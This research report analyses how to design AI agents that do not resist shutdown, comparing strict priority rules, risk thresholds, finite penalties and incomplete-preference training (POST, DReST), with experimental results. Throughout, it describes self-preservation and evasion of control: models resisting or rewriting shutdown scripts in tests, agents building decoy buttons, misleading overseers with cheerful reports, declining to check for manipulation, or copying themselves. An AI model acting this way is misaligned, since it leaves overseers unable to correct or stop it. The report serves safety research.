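The agent will also accept any risk below its limit, e, if doing so improves its task score at all. It will choose a plan with a risk of 0.99e over a plan with no risk, even if the riskier plan scores only a trillionth of a point higher.

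Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, develops a more refined version. Barrington argues that an AI system could want its button to stay unpressed and still recognise two absolute duties: not to interfere with the button, and to comply when someone presses it. In the formal model, each act has an expected deontic weight, which measures how far it upholds or violates the agent's duties, and an expected value. The agent rounds the first number to the nearest multiple of n, where n depends on the context, and uses the second to break ties:

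(expected deontic weight rounded to the nearest n, expected value).

If n is 0.01, the risks of the idle and productive plans both round to 0, and the agent does the work. Because Barrington rounds expected weights rather than probabilities, the agent can still distinguish a small chance of killing one person from the same chance of killing a billion. Barrington also thinks violations should generally count against an act's value, so that, all else equal, the agent prefers the lower of two risks that round to the same number.

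The rounding rule also violates Better Chances. If Y now has a risk of n, a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of X and a 40 per cent chance of Y has a risk of 0.4n, which rounds to 0. The agent prefers X to Y, but it prefers this lottery, worth 4, to one with a 90 per cent chance of X and a 10 per cent chance of Y, worth 1.

### A reason not to find out

Barrington accepts that such agents violate the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence. In one example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line, firing will kill her, but not firing will lead to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is in line, firing will only frighten her. If a 0.01 risk of killing rounds to zero, Ronnie should fire, because he might save many lives. Yet if he knew whether the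 chamber in line was loaded, he should not fire in either case.

Barrington defends this pattern. If Ronnie knew the chamber was loaded, his duty would forbid firing, and if he knew it was empty, firing would achieve nothing. He is both free to fire and has a reason to do it only because he is uncertain. Barrington adds that, given plausible assumptions, anyone with absolute duties must give up either the sure-thing principle or transitivity. The two repairs illustrate this choice, since ignoring small differences breaks transitivity and treating small risks as zero breaks independence.

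The defence is less reassuring for an agent with a shutdown button, because the agent can have a reason not to check whether it is manipulating anyone. Suppose a plan worth 10 has a 0.004 chance of being manipulation, which rounds to 0, and the agent could check without using any resources. An agent that checks will drop the plan if it finds manipulation, so its expected value is 0.996 × 10 = 9.96. If it doesn't check, its expected value is 10. Both options score 0 on tier 1, so the agent chooses the one with the higher expected value and doesn't check.

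Barrington suggests counting violations against value, which can correct this. If each violation also subtracts more than 10 points in tier 2, the agent checks. But the problem would return with a plan worth more than this finite deduction.

### Small risks add up

Suppose the agent writes a progress report every day. A more cheerful version is slightly better for the task but has a 0.004 chance of misleading the people who might press the button. That chance rounds to 0, so the agent always writes the cheerful version. After 250 reports, the chance that at least one has misled somebody is 1 − 0.996²⁵⁰, or about 63 per cent.

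An agent that penalises changes in the probability of a press could exploit the rounding. Suppose it measures each change against what would happen if it left the button alone from then on. It could then lower the probability by 0.004 a hundred times. Each change would round to 0, but together they would take the probability from 0.5 to 0.1, as Prevent does in the running example.

Barrington suggests making the rounding finer once an agent has taken some risk. Huemer considers a similar limit on whole sequences of acts, but objects that it would rule out almost any criminal justice system, since even a very cautious one would exceed the limit over millions of trials. An AI agent that takes a million actions and is allowed a total risk of 0.01 can take an average risk of only one in 100 million per action. Once it has used up the total, it goes back to choosing the idle plan.

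Huemer also asks whose acts should count towards the limit. If everyone's acts count, a risk that somebody else took yesterday could make an act impermissible today. If only the agent's own acts count, two juries might need different standards of proof for the same evidence, depending on the cases they had heard before. An AI agent with its own allowance could increase the total by making copies of itself, but if the copies shared one allowance, a single careless copy could stop all the others from working.

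Limiting the risk to each person doesn't help either. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war by destroying one of ten cities at random. Nobody in those cities faces more than a 10 per cent risk, although a million people are certain to die. Similarly, if ten people could press the button and the limit were 10 per cent each, an agent could deceive one of them at random.

### What counts as one outcome?

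Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance about risk. As Smith describes the method, it ignores sufficiently improbable outcomes.

Smith objects that the result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose ten pills in a pile of 10 million are poisoned, the rest cure headaches, and one may ignore chances below one in 5 million. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of only one in 10 million, so one may ignore them all. If every pill counts separately, one may ignore every outcome and has no basis for a decision. Lee-Stronach avoids this last problem by comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely one, but Smith shows that finer divisions can still change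 the verdict.

An agent that could choose how to divide outcomes might ignore a large risk of manipulation by treating each way of misleading someone as a separate outcome. Barrington's rounding avoids this problem because the expected number of violations is the same however the agent divides them.

Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, meaning they would need a special explanation. A fatal accident on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need one, but drawing a poisoned pill at random would not, so one can't ignore that risk even if it is one in a billion. Dividing an outcome into parts doesn't get round the rule, because at least one part is always as normal as the whole. Smith admits the troubling consequence that the rule could class a highly probable outcome as negligible.

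This rule might let an agent ignore the chance that one routine message prevents a press. But if the agent writes to millions of people, it would be normal for one of them to misunderstand. The agent could not ignore that risk, however small, and would again have to choose the plan that minimised it.

### Putting a finite price on risk

Huemer prefers to give up strict priority. If a violation that is certain has a finite weight W against an act, a violation with probability p has weight pW. Suppose an agent loses 1 million points for each manipulation. The productive plan's extra risk of 0.000001 then lowers the agent's expected score by 1 point, while the work adds 1,000, so the agent chooses that plan.

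If the agent could never gain more than 100,000 points, it would also never choose an act it knew was manipulation. It satisfies Transitivity and Better Chances, and has no reason to avoid free information. But it would accept a 5 per cent risk of manipulation for any gain above 50,000 points.

A larger penalty makes the agent more cautious but less useful. At 1 billion points, the expected loss from the productive plan's extra risk equals the plan's gain, and at any higher penalty the agent stays idle. Under strict priority, the agent stays idle however much the work is worth. A designer who sets a finite penalty has to decide how much risk the work is worth, but setting a tolerance threshold requires much the same decision.

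### Scoring the act

A designer can keep strict priority and restore the ties by scoring the agent's chosen act instead of the chance of a bad result, as the manipulation-first order does. Suppose tier 1 deducts a point whenever the agent sends a command to the button's controller. If the agent can be certain that neither plan involves sending one, both score exactly 0, and it chooses the productive plan. This method doesn't round scores, so the order still satisfies Transitivity and Better Chances.

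The difficulty is defining the act sharply enough.

| What tier 1 forbids | Can the agent be certain it is complying? | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sending commands to the button's controller | Yes, if it can inspect its commands | Persuasion, threats and decoy buttons |
| Contacting anyone who can press the button | Only if it knows who they are | Decoy buttons and messages passed on by others |
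| Acting in order to change the probability of a press | Only if it knows its own purposes | Influence as a side effect |
| Changing the probability of a press | Almost never | Little that the agent can foresee |

The definitions that cover more methods are generally harder to apply with certainty. The second definition also directly reduces the agent's usefulness, because the people who can press the button may be the ones the agent works for.

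Forbidding a purpose may provide wide coverage but not certainty. Huemer discusses a similar idea based on the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm someone intends from harm they merely foresee. One objection is that people can't be completely certain of their own intentions, since some may be unconscious. He considers limiting the rule to conscious intentions, but it's unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI system.

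Another objection concerns a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender. The pilot could say that he didn't specifically intend to harm innocent people, because the plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. Similarly, an agent that sends its operators soothing messages could aim to keep them calm, whether or not this made them less likely to press the button. Huemer expects defenders of the doctrine to reply that the pilot had good reason to believe the people were innocent. A designer could likewise forbid messages that the agent has good reason to believe will affect whether the operators press the button. But the designer would then have to say how probable the effect must be, and so would again have to choose a threshold.

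## Can a strict priority be given to a real system?

Engineers can build a strict priority into the rule an agent uses to choose actions, if they tolerate some error. But nobody knows how to ensure that tier 1 covers every kind of manipulation, and strict priority doesn't prevent the kinds that tier 1 omits. Engineers have less control over language models. They can train a model to favour one objective over another, or tell it in a prompt that shutdown comes first, but neither guarantees that the model will always act on that ranking.

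### Which conditions could training break?

For each condition of his theorems, Thornley asks whether we could feasibly train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. He finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

| Condition | Thornley's assessment |
|---|---|
| Backward Induction | Without it, an agent wouldn't think even one step ahead |
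| Better Chances | An agent seems to need it to act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Transitivity, and Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Training might succeed, but it is hard to see how the violation would help |
| Option Set Independence | Armstrong's correcting term shows some promise, but has the failings that Soares and colleagues found |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | A natural target, but at most part of the solution |
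| Completeness | He is exploring this in separate work |

The manipulation-first order breaks the fifth of these, so a designer who wants that order has to give the agent an aversion to manipulation. Thornley suggests that developers might train this by putting the agent in an environment where it can block someone's access to the button, and giving it less reward when it does. Eventually, the agent reliably lets the person press the button.

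The developers may think they have taught the agent not to manipulate the shutdown button when it has only learned not to block the button. They can also train it not to use lies, threats or decoy buttons, but nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell whether the agent would then have one general aversion to manipulation or a collection of specific ones. Thornley considers the collection a real possibility because there seems to be no simple formula for what counts as button manipulation.

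### Why strict priority doesn't fill the gaps

As the earlier decoy case showed, a method that tier 1 doesn't count ties with leaving the button alone. Suppose an agent knows three ways to make a press less likely, and its training covered only two of them. (The examples in this part are original.)

| Method | Gain in expected task value | Does tier 1 count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the button | 4 | Yes |
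| Misleading people | 3 | Yes |
| Building a decoy | 2 | No |

The agent builds the decoy whether the penalty for each counted attempt is 5 or 5,000, and it also does so under strict priority. Giving tier 1 more importance affects only the acts that tier 1 already counts.

Strict priority helps with acts that the agent only partly recognises as manipulation. Suppose tier 1 uses a learned score that runs from 0 for harmless acts to 1 for clear manipulation, and building a decoy scores 0.001. An agent that multiplies this score by a penalty of 500 loses only 0.5 points for the decoy, so it builds one. A lexical agent doesn't build it if leaving the button alone scores 0.

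But a learned score will seldom be exactly 0 for anything, so without a tolerance the lexical agent will usually stay idle. A tolerance of 0.002 can get it working again, but it also makes the decoy tie again. Methods that nobody trained against are likely to get some of the lowest scores, so a tolerance tends to permit them.

### Learning from ranked rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a reward, which is usually a single number. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that accept several rewards in order of priority. The agent learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the first reward. Among the policies that do this, it looks for one that maximises the second, and so on. One of the algorithms generalises a method that Gábor and colleagues published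 in 1998.

Their value-based algorithms estimate, for each reward separately, how much the agent can expect in the long run after each action. To choose an action, the agent

1. finds the highest estimate for the first reward, and keeps every action whose estimate is within a tolerance, τ, of it;
2. repeats this with the second reward among the actions it has kept, and so on down the list;
3. picks at random from whatever is left.

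The agent needs the tolerance because its estimates contain errors. The invented figures below illustrate this for an agent with a manipulation-first order. The true tier 1 values are 0, 0 and −1.

| Action | Estimated tier 1 value | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | −0.01 | 0 |
| Work and choose Leave | −0.02 | 5 |
| Work and choose Prevent | −1.01 | 9 |

If τ is 0, an error in the second decimal place makes the agent idle. If τ is 0.1, the agent works and leaves the button alone. If τ is 1.5, all three actions pass the first step, and the agent chooses Prevent.

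Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent's policy converges to a lexically optimal one if τ is above 0 but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. They call this condition "quite strong", because designers can't generally know that difference in advance. Taken literally, the condition also fails whenever two actions tie exactly, which is the only case where a lower tier matters, so it presumably concerns only nonzero differences.

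For other tolerances, the paper proves a weaker result. With a tolerance of τ and a discount factor of γ, the agent's long-run shortfall on the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ). If τ is 0.01, this limit is 0.1 when γ is 0.9, but 1 when γ is 0.99, which is as much as the agent would lose by manipulating the button at the first step. A more patient agent therefore needs a smaller tolerance for the same guarantee.

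The convergence proof also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, so the agent learns not to manipulate its button partly by manipulating it. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms guarantee a safe policy at the end of learning, but not safety during it. Developers could train the agent in a simulation, but it would then learn only about the kinds of manipulation that the simulation allows.

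The other family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. These algorithms improve the second reward as long as the first doesn't fall more than τ below the level already reached. They learn all the rewards at once, but adjust more slowly for those with lower priority. Each update in effect follows a weighted sum of the objectives, and the algorithm keeps revising the weights, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right ones in advance.

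### How the algorithms performed

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three earlier methods for learning under safety constraints. They ran each algorithm ten times in each of three simulated environments, with the safety cost in tier 1 and the task reward in tier 2.

| Environment | Safety cost | Result for the lexical algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Leaving a safe region | All quite safe. The value-based one earned about as much as algorithms with no safety constraint, and the policy-based ones earned less |
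| Crossing a grid to a goal | Entering unsafe squares | The value-based one was the safest of all but earned nothing. The policy-based ones earned the most |
| Driving through a busy intersection | Collisions | About as many collisions as a random agent, but rising task reward |

The value-based agent on the grid behaved like one that chooses the idle plan. The environment moved the agent in a random direction a tenth of the time, so any route past an unsafe square carried some risk.

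Skalse and colleagues describe the intersection result as failing "gracefully", because the algorithms improved the second objective when the first was too difficult. This would be the wrong way to fail with a shutdown button. If an agent can't learn which actions count as manipulation, tier 1 ranks all its actions about the same, and the agent chooses whichever is best for the task.

Later work has extended these methods. *LPPG-RL* (2025) handles continuous problems, such as changing lanes in a car. It searches for policy changes compatible with all the higher-priority objectives, and needs no hand-set weights. *LexiSafe* (2026) ranks safety above reward in offline learning, where an agent learns from recorded data. With this approach, a designer could avoid letting the agent practise manipulation, but the recordings would still need to include enough examples of it.

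*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) is about agents that get round a norm instead of violating it. Its basic lexical agent first minimises violations, then minimises non-compliance with norms that the agent itself has defeated, and only then maximises reward. According to the paper, this order limits basic cases of norm avoidance but fails when there is a second, fully compliant path to the objective. A longer order adds two more tiers above reward, one for reaching the goal and one for overall compliance. An agent that avoids shutdown commands so that it never has to disobey one presents a similar problem, and the solution is again to change what the tiers measure.

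### Ranked objectives in a language model

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) applied ranked objectives to a language model with about 30 billion parameters. They first trained specialist models, each with a particular strength, such as reasoning correctly or being concise. A student model then answered maths problems, and the method checked each answer against the objectives in order. The first objective that the answer failed determined which specialist would correct it. If the correction conflicted with a higher-priority specialist, the method removed the conflicting part.

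The table shows the percentage of the specialists' improvement that the student kept. A negative number means the student became worse than the original model. The last two columns are for models that Jang and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of rewards.

| Objective, in order of priority | Ranked | Equal weights | Weight of 25 on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90.6 | −373.4 | −25.7 |
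| Correct reasoning | 88.6 | −265.0 | 5.6 |
| Checking the work | −6.8 | −161.5 | −35.6 |
| Efficient reasoning | −2.4 | 95.1 | 36.0 |
| Concise answers | 28.0 | 182.1 | 46.3 |

With equal weights, the model learned to write much shorter answers, and its accuracy fell from 71.1 to 55.9 per cent. A larger weight on correct answers prevented most of this damage. The ranked method did far better than the other combined methods on the top two objectives, where the best of them kept 57.1 and 63.5 per cent, but it achieved nothing on the third and fourth. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that strict ordering can starve the later specialists, and describe the method as a local heuristic that doesn't guarantee the best policy overall. The accuracy figure has a standard error of 15 points and comes from a single training run on maths problems.

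The ranking determined which corrections the student received, but the finished model doesn't use a list of tiers when it answers. Thornley's theorems are about the preferences an agent has after training, whatever reward its developers used. Skalse and colleagues' value-based agents, by contrast, apply the ranking every time they choose an action.

### Telling a model that shutdown comes first

Developers can also state a priority in the prompt. In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment, where the tasks were maths problems, this cut Grok 4's resistance to shutdown to 2 per cent. Thorstad reports that resistance was 67 per cent with a weaker instruction to comply even if shutdown interrupted the task.

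*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) reports the DeepMind follow-up mentioned earlier, a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,000 runs for each instruction.

| What the prompt told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing shutdown | 7% |
| To comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| That shutdown takes precedence over other instructions | 100% |
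| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

They counted any delay as non-compliance, so the 93 per cent in the first row includes runs in which the model did not successfully resist shutdown. The third prompt also explained how to comply, so the stated priority may not account for the whole increase from 84 to 100 per cent. Two other models, o3 and o4-mini, complied in all 500 runs with the clearer prompts. When the shutdown request came after the maths task was finished, all three models complied every time, even with the original instructions.

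These results suggest that the models were unsure which instruction mattered more, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda see little evidence here that the models value survival for its own sake. But they don't claim that their prompts would work elsewhere. In their tests, the clarified prompts from Schlatter's group produced less compliance than their own. If a model had a strict priority for shutdown, small differences in wording shouldn't matter once it understood the request.

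A perfect score cannot establish a strict priority either. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. In both experiments, the models had already received notice of the shutdown, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model would try to influence people before they decided to shut it down.

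Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Schlatter and colleagues' results that future systems will resist shutdown when they are about to cause a catastrophe:

- No model in the experiment could have caused significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- Most of the problem lay with Grok 4, and the results for the other twelve models may even count against widespread resistance.
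- Clearer instructions removed the resistance in the follow-up.

Newer tests weaken the second and third reasons. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into agents' work on two benchmarks and into 50 recorded sessions with software developers. In each setting, some of the seven models tested failed to comply, despite explicit instructions and a way to check that the request was genuine. Four models had failure rates of at most 1.1 per cent on both benchmarks, but six of the seven failed more often on one benchmark than on the other. So a model that complies in one setting may not comply in another, as we would expect if Thornley's worry about generality is right.

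Like Grok 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted shutdown at a high rate, according to *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026). It resisted in 40 per cent of the relevant tests without added guardrails, in an assessment that DeepSeek commissioned from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. These were scripted tests, not observations of the model in ordinary use.

### Ranking instructions

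A language model's system prompt contains standing instructions, which typically should take precedence over what a user writes. Benavoli and colleagues suggest making this precedence strict, so that no user request could outweigh a system-level instruction. Current models don't reliably follow such a ranking. Benavoli and colleagues report that most models in Schlatter's experiment became more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt instead of the user prompt.

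If a model did follow the ranking strictly, the wording of the top instruction would matter a great deal. "Never interfere with the shutdown button" restricts the model's own acts, as the manipulation-first order does, so the model can fully satisfy it by leaving the button alone and then turn to the user's task. "Make sure that people can always shut you down" sets an outcome to promote. The model can nearly always do a little more to promote that outcome, so strict priority leads to the same unlimited guarding of the button as an order that puts a working button first.

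## Would giving up completeness work better than giving up continuity?

Giving up completeness can remove the agent's reason to influence the shutdown button by any method, including methods nobody thought to forbid, which giving up continuity can't do by itself. But an agent with incomplete preferences also gives no weight to staying on when that would be useful, so it achieves less. Researchers have so far trained such preferences only into small models.

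### Four trajectories

Completeness is a condition of the Second and Third Theorems, while continuity is a condition of neither. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to violate completeness in a particular way. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it

- has a preference between many pairs of trajectories in which it shuts down after the same length of time, and
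- lacks a preference between every pair in which it shuts down after different lengths of time.

He defines preference by behaviour. An agent that prefers X to Y always chooses X over Y, and an agent that lacks a preference between them chooses at random.

An original example with four trajectories shows why POST needs preferential gaps. The fact-discovering agent can shut down early or late and discover 3 or 4 facts in either case.

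| | 3 facts | 4 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Short | S3 | S4 |
| Long | L3 | L4 |

Suppose the agent prefers S4 to S3 and L4 to L3. POST requires it to have no preference between either short trajectory and either long one. If it were indifferent between S3 and L3, it would prefer L4 to S3, because L4 is better than L3, and POST rules that out. The same reasoning works for the other three pairs, so all four must be preferential gaps rather than cases of indifference.

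A complete lexical order has no gaps, so at best two of the four pairs are tied, S3 with L3 and S4 with L4.

The First Theorem requires a preference between U and P. These differ in length because the agent shuts down at once in P and later in U. If the agent lacks preferences between lotteries of different lengths, as well as between trajectories of different lengths, the theorem doesn't apply.

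### From random choice to leaving the button alone

If Prevent led to a long trajectory and Leave to a short one, an agent with POST alone would choose between them at random, and so would sometimes resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the wider world never faces such a choice, because it is never certain when it will shut down. Each action leaves some chance of every length, and the actions differ only in how likely each length is. He calls two lotteries "same-length" if they give a positive probability to exactly the same lengths.

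To get from POST to an agent that doesn't resist shutdown, he needs several further conditions.

| Further conditions | What follows |
|---|---|
| Negative Dominance, Acyclicity, Non-Arbitrariness | The agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries |
| If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts | Neutrality: the agent never pays to move probability from one length to another |
| Maximality, Resisting Shutdown is Costly | The agent doesn't resist shutdown |

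Negative Dominance means an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second. Acyclicity forbids circular preferences. Non-Arbitrariness concerns lotteries that share some trajectory lengths but not all. If the agent has any preferences between such lotteries, it must have them in the clearest cases, where it very probably gets a better trajectory and never gets a worse one. Thornley shows that these preferences would be circular, so the agent can have no preferences between such lotteries.

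He illustrates the condition about costly shifts with an ice cream shop where a wheel determines the flavour. A customer who has no preference between the flavours won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lengths won't sacrifice anything to make one more likely.

Maximality means that the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among the options that remain. The last condition, Resisting Shutdown is Costly, is about the agent's situation. For every way of resisting shutdown, there must be a way of allowing it that is at least as good at every possible length and better at one or more.

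The running example shows how Neutrality works. (This calculation is original.) Suppose Prevent costs 1 unit of task value.

| Action | Value if pressed | Value if not pressed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Prevent, cost 1 | −1 | 9 | 8 |

An agent that cares only about expected task value chooses Prevent. A neutral agent chooses Leave because Leave is better in both middle columns. It would not give up even a trillionth of a unit to choose Prevent, so its price of manipulation is zero. But if Prevent uses no resources, the two options tie in both columns, and the agent may choose Prevent at random. Thornley expects this to be very rare, since resisting nearly always uses some resources.

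He discusses several exceptions:

- An agent that makes paperclips might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. He suggests having several ways to shut the agent down.
- An agent might take the fact that it resisted and survived as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make more paperclips if it survives after resisting.
- Like an agent with utility indifference, a neutral agent can have a reason to manage the news.

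In Thornley's example of managing the news, a coin toss determines whether an agent can earn $3 more or nothing more. The agent can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown only if the news is good. If it survives to the last step, it expects $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, because the robot makes good news a larger share of the cases in which the agent survives. The robot doesn't change what the agent expects from an earlier shutdown, so the agent builds it if it's free but not if it costs a dollar. Thornley thinks that designers can make such commitments expensive, and that an agent would tend to choose the cheapest method, which people could easily notice.

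Because of cases like this, neutral agents also violate independence, which every lexical order satisfies. Incomplete preferences can also lead an agent to make a series of trades in which it pays for something it could have had free. Some people expect agents to complete their preferences to avoid this loss. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid it by making a plan and sticking to it.

### Training an agent to be neutral

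*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) develops a reward scheme for this purpose, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests it on more capable systems.

The agent repeats the same task many times and gets less reward if it keeps choosing the same length. If it collects a coin of value c, its reward is

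λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the number of the current run, a is how many times the agent chose this length in earlier runs, and k is the number of available lengths. The number m is the most the agent could have collected at the length it chose, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first two runs. If it chooses the long one again, the scheme multiplies its reward by 0.9. If it switches, the multiplier is about 1.11. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't deliberately alternate. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much reward as it can in the time available.

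Cullen and colleagues measure two things. Neutrality, in this sense, is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses equally often between two. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose, averaged over lengths.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports on reinforcement learning agents trained to collect coins in small grids, each with a button that delays shutdown. The agents trained on 976 grids and were tested at the end on 200 new ones. The table gives the test results from a later version of the paper, which also covers two language models with about 8 billion parameters. PPO and A2C are standard learning algorithms. The comparison agents on the grids learned from ordinary rewards, and the comparison language models had no DReST training.

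| System | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agent | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| A2C agent | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

The language models answered multiple-choice questions about tasks such as writing a policy memo. They could keep the default shutdown time or request a later one, and do better or worse work in either case. After training, they chose each shutdown time in about half of their answers and almost never chose the worse work.

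Another test is closer to the shutdown problem because it checks whether the models will accept lower scores to influence when they shut down. In one of its 500 prompts, a model is drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60 per cent chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40 per cent chance of a later one, with a score of 9. It can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30 per cent, but its scores then fall to 3 and 8. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, yet a neutral agent would refuse because the score is lower whether shutdown comes early or late.

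| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

The models had trained only on choices between outcomes that were certain, so this is some evidence that POST training leads to Neutrality. But a fully neutral agent would never sacrifice anything to influence shutdown, and these models still do so with a probability of 23 to 30 per cent. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have raised its score at every length, which Neutrality doesn't require. In an earlier experiment with a smaller model, where delaying shutdown meant influencing a human overseer, training cut the rate of doing so from 91 to 47 per cent.

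Thornley argues that POST is easier to train than an aversion to manipulation. Developers can observe how long a trajectory lasts, whereas what counts as manipulation depends on complex human preferences. The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* does not directly compare how well the two generalise, leaving that to future work.

### The value of staying on

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents give up too much. In his example, an agent in a grid has two timesteps, but can get three more by pressing a button. Under one policy, the agent presses the button and collects both coins. Under the other, it takes the coin it can reach in two steps and stops. Ordinary training favours the first policy, while a DReST agent chooses between them at random. Both policies count as maximally useful, because under each one the agent collects every coin it can reach in the time it has.

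The loss can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the short trajectory is worth 2 and the long one 1,002. An agent that always extends its time gets 1,002, but one that extends it half the time gets 502 on average. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. The tax-dodger ignores how paying affects his chance of going to jail, just as the agent ignores how its actions affect how long it runs.

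Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would better match the ordinary idea of usefulness. They don't use that measure because scoring high on it would require preferring longer trajectories, which violates POST.

Thornley offers a partial answer. In deployment, every length has some probability, so a neutral agent doesn't pick a length at random. Under a stronger condition, Neutrality+, it adds up an action's expected utility at each length and ignores how the action changes the probability of each length. Such an agent can invest. If it can earn the user 1 dollar now or 3 dollars at the next timestep, it waits, because earning now gives a sum of 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting gives 0 + 3 = 3. It will also try to avoid being hit by a car if designers define shutdown as receiving a particular signal, since a crash then doesn't count as shutdown.

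Thornley accepts that an agent with incomplete preferences will be reckless about shutdown. In one example, the agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next timestep. Honest work carries a 1% chance of shutdown before then, and theft a 99% chance. Working has an expected value of $100 and stealing only $3, but the agent steals because that leaves it a dollar richer whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

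Retraining answers a worry about safety better than it answers Thorstad. It can correct a particular reckless choice, but a neutral agent still won't sacrifice anything to keep doing valuable work. An agent with the manipulation-first order does better here. If neither working nor stealing counts as manipulation, it compares (0, 100) with (0, 3) and works. However, the same incentive to keep running that stops it from stealing also leads it to build decoy buttons.

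### Combining the two

Benavoli and colleagues mention that designers can combine lexical orders with incomplete preferences. The analysis here is this report's own. Suppose tier 1 counts the agent's current choice of Prevent or Cause, and the agent's preferences about the task, which rank below tier 1, satisfy POST and Neutrality.

| Theorem | Effect of the manipulation tier | Effect of the incomplete tier |
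|---|---|---|
| First | Breaks Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Leaves no preference between U and P |
| Second | None | Breaks Completeness |
| Third | Breaks Pareto Indifference | Breaks Completeness |

Each tier also covers some methods that the other does not. The next table shows what three agents do when a method lowers the probability of a press as much as Prevent does.

| Method | Manipulation-first, complete | Neutral only | Both |
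|---|---|---|---|
| Counted in tier 1, free | Leaves button alone | May manipulate at random | Leaves button alone |
| Counted in tier 1, costs 1 | Leaves button alone | Leaves button alone | Leaves button alone |
| Not counted, free | Manipulates | May manipulate at random | May manipulate at random |
| Not counted, costs 1 | Manipulates | Leaves button alone | Leaves button alone |

The only gap left in the table is a free method that tier 1 doesn't count. Uncounted methods that bring a gain at some particular length, like the robot in the coin example, are also not always ruled out.

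With the combination, the lower tier still matters only when plans tie exactly on tier 1, which is the main weakness of strict priority. The combination can also violate POST if tier 1 counts later manipulation. A short trajectory without manipulation then ranks above a long one with it, so an agent that expects a bad update has a reason to get itself shut down. To avoid this, the designer can apply the manipulation tier only when comparing trajectories of the same length.

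Once the agent is neutral, though, the aversion seldom needs strict priority. Suppose that at each length the agent ranks the task first and uses leaving the button alone only to break ties. With a complete order, this tie-breaker failed because Prevent gained the agent 4, but a neutral agent sees no such gain. If Prevent doesn't lower the task score, it ties with Leave on the task at both lengths, so the tie-breaker makes the agent choose Leave. Deducting a hundredth of a point for Prevent would have the same effect without breaking continuity. Thornley likewise notes that even a "weak and patchy" aversion helps, because it gives the agent some reason not to resist.

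A stronger aversion matters when manipulation improves the result for at least one length. In the coin example, the robot adds about $0.83 to the sum the agent maximises, so a tie-breaker would not stop the agent from building it. A deduction larger than the gain, or giving the aversion strict priority, would stop the agent, but only if building the robot counted as manipulation.
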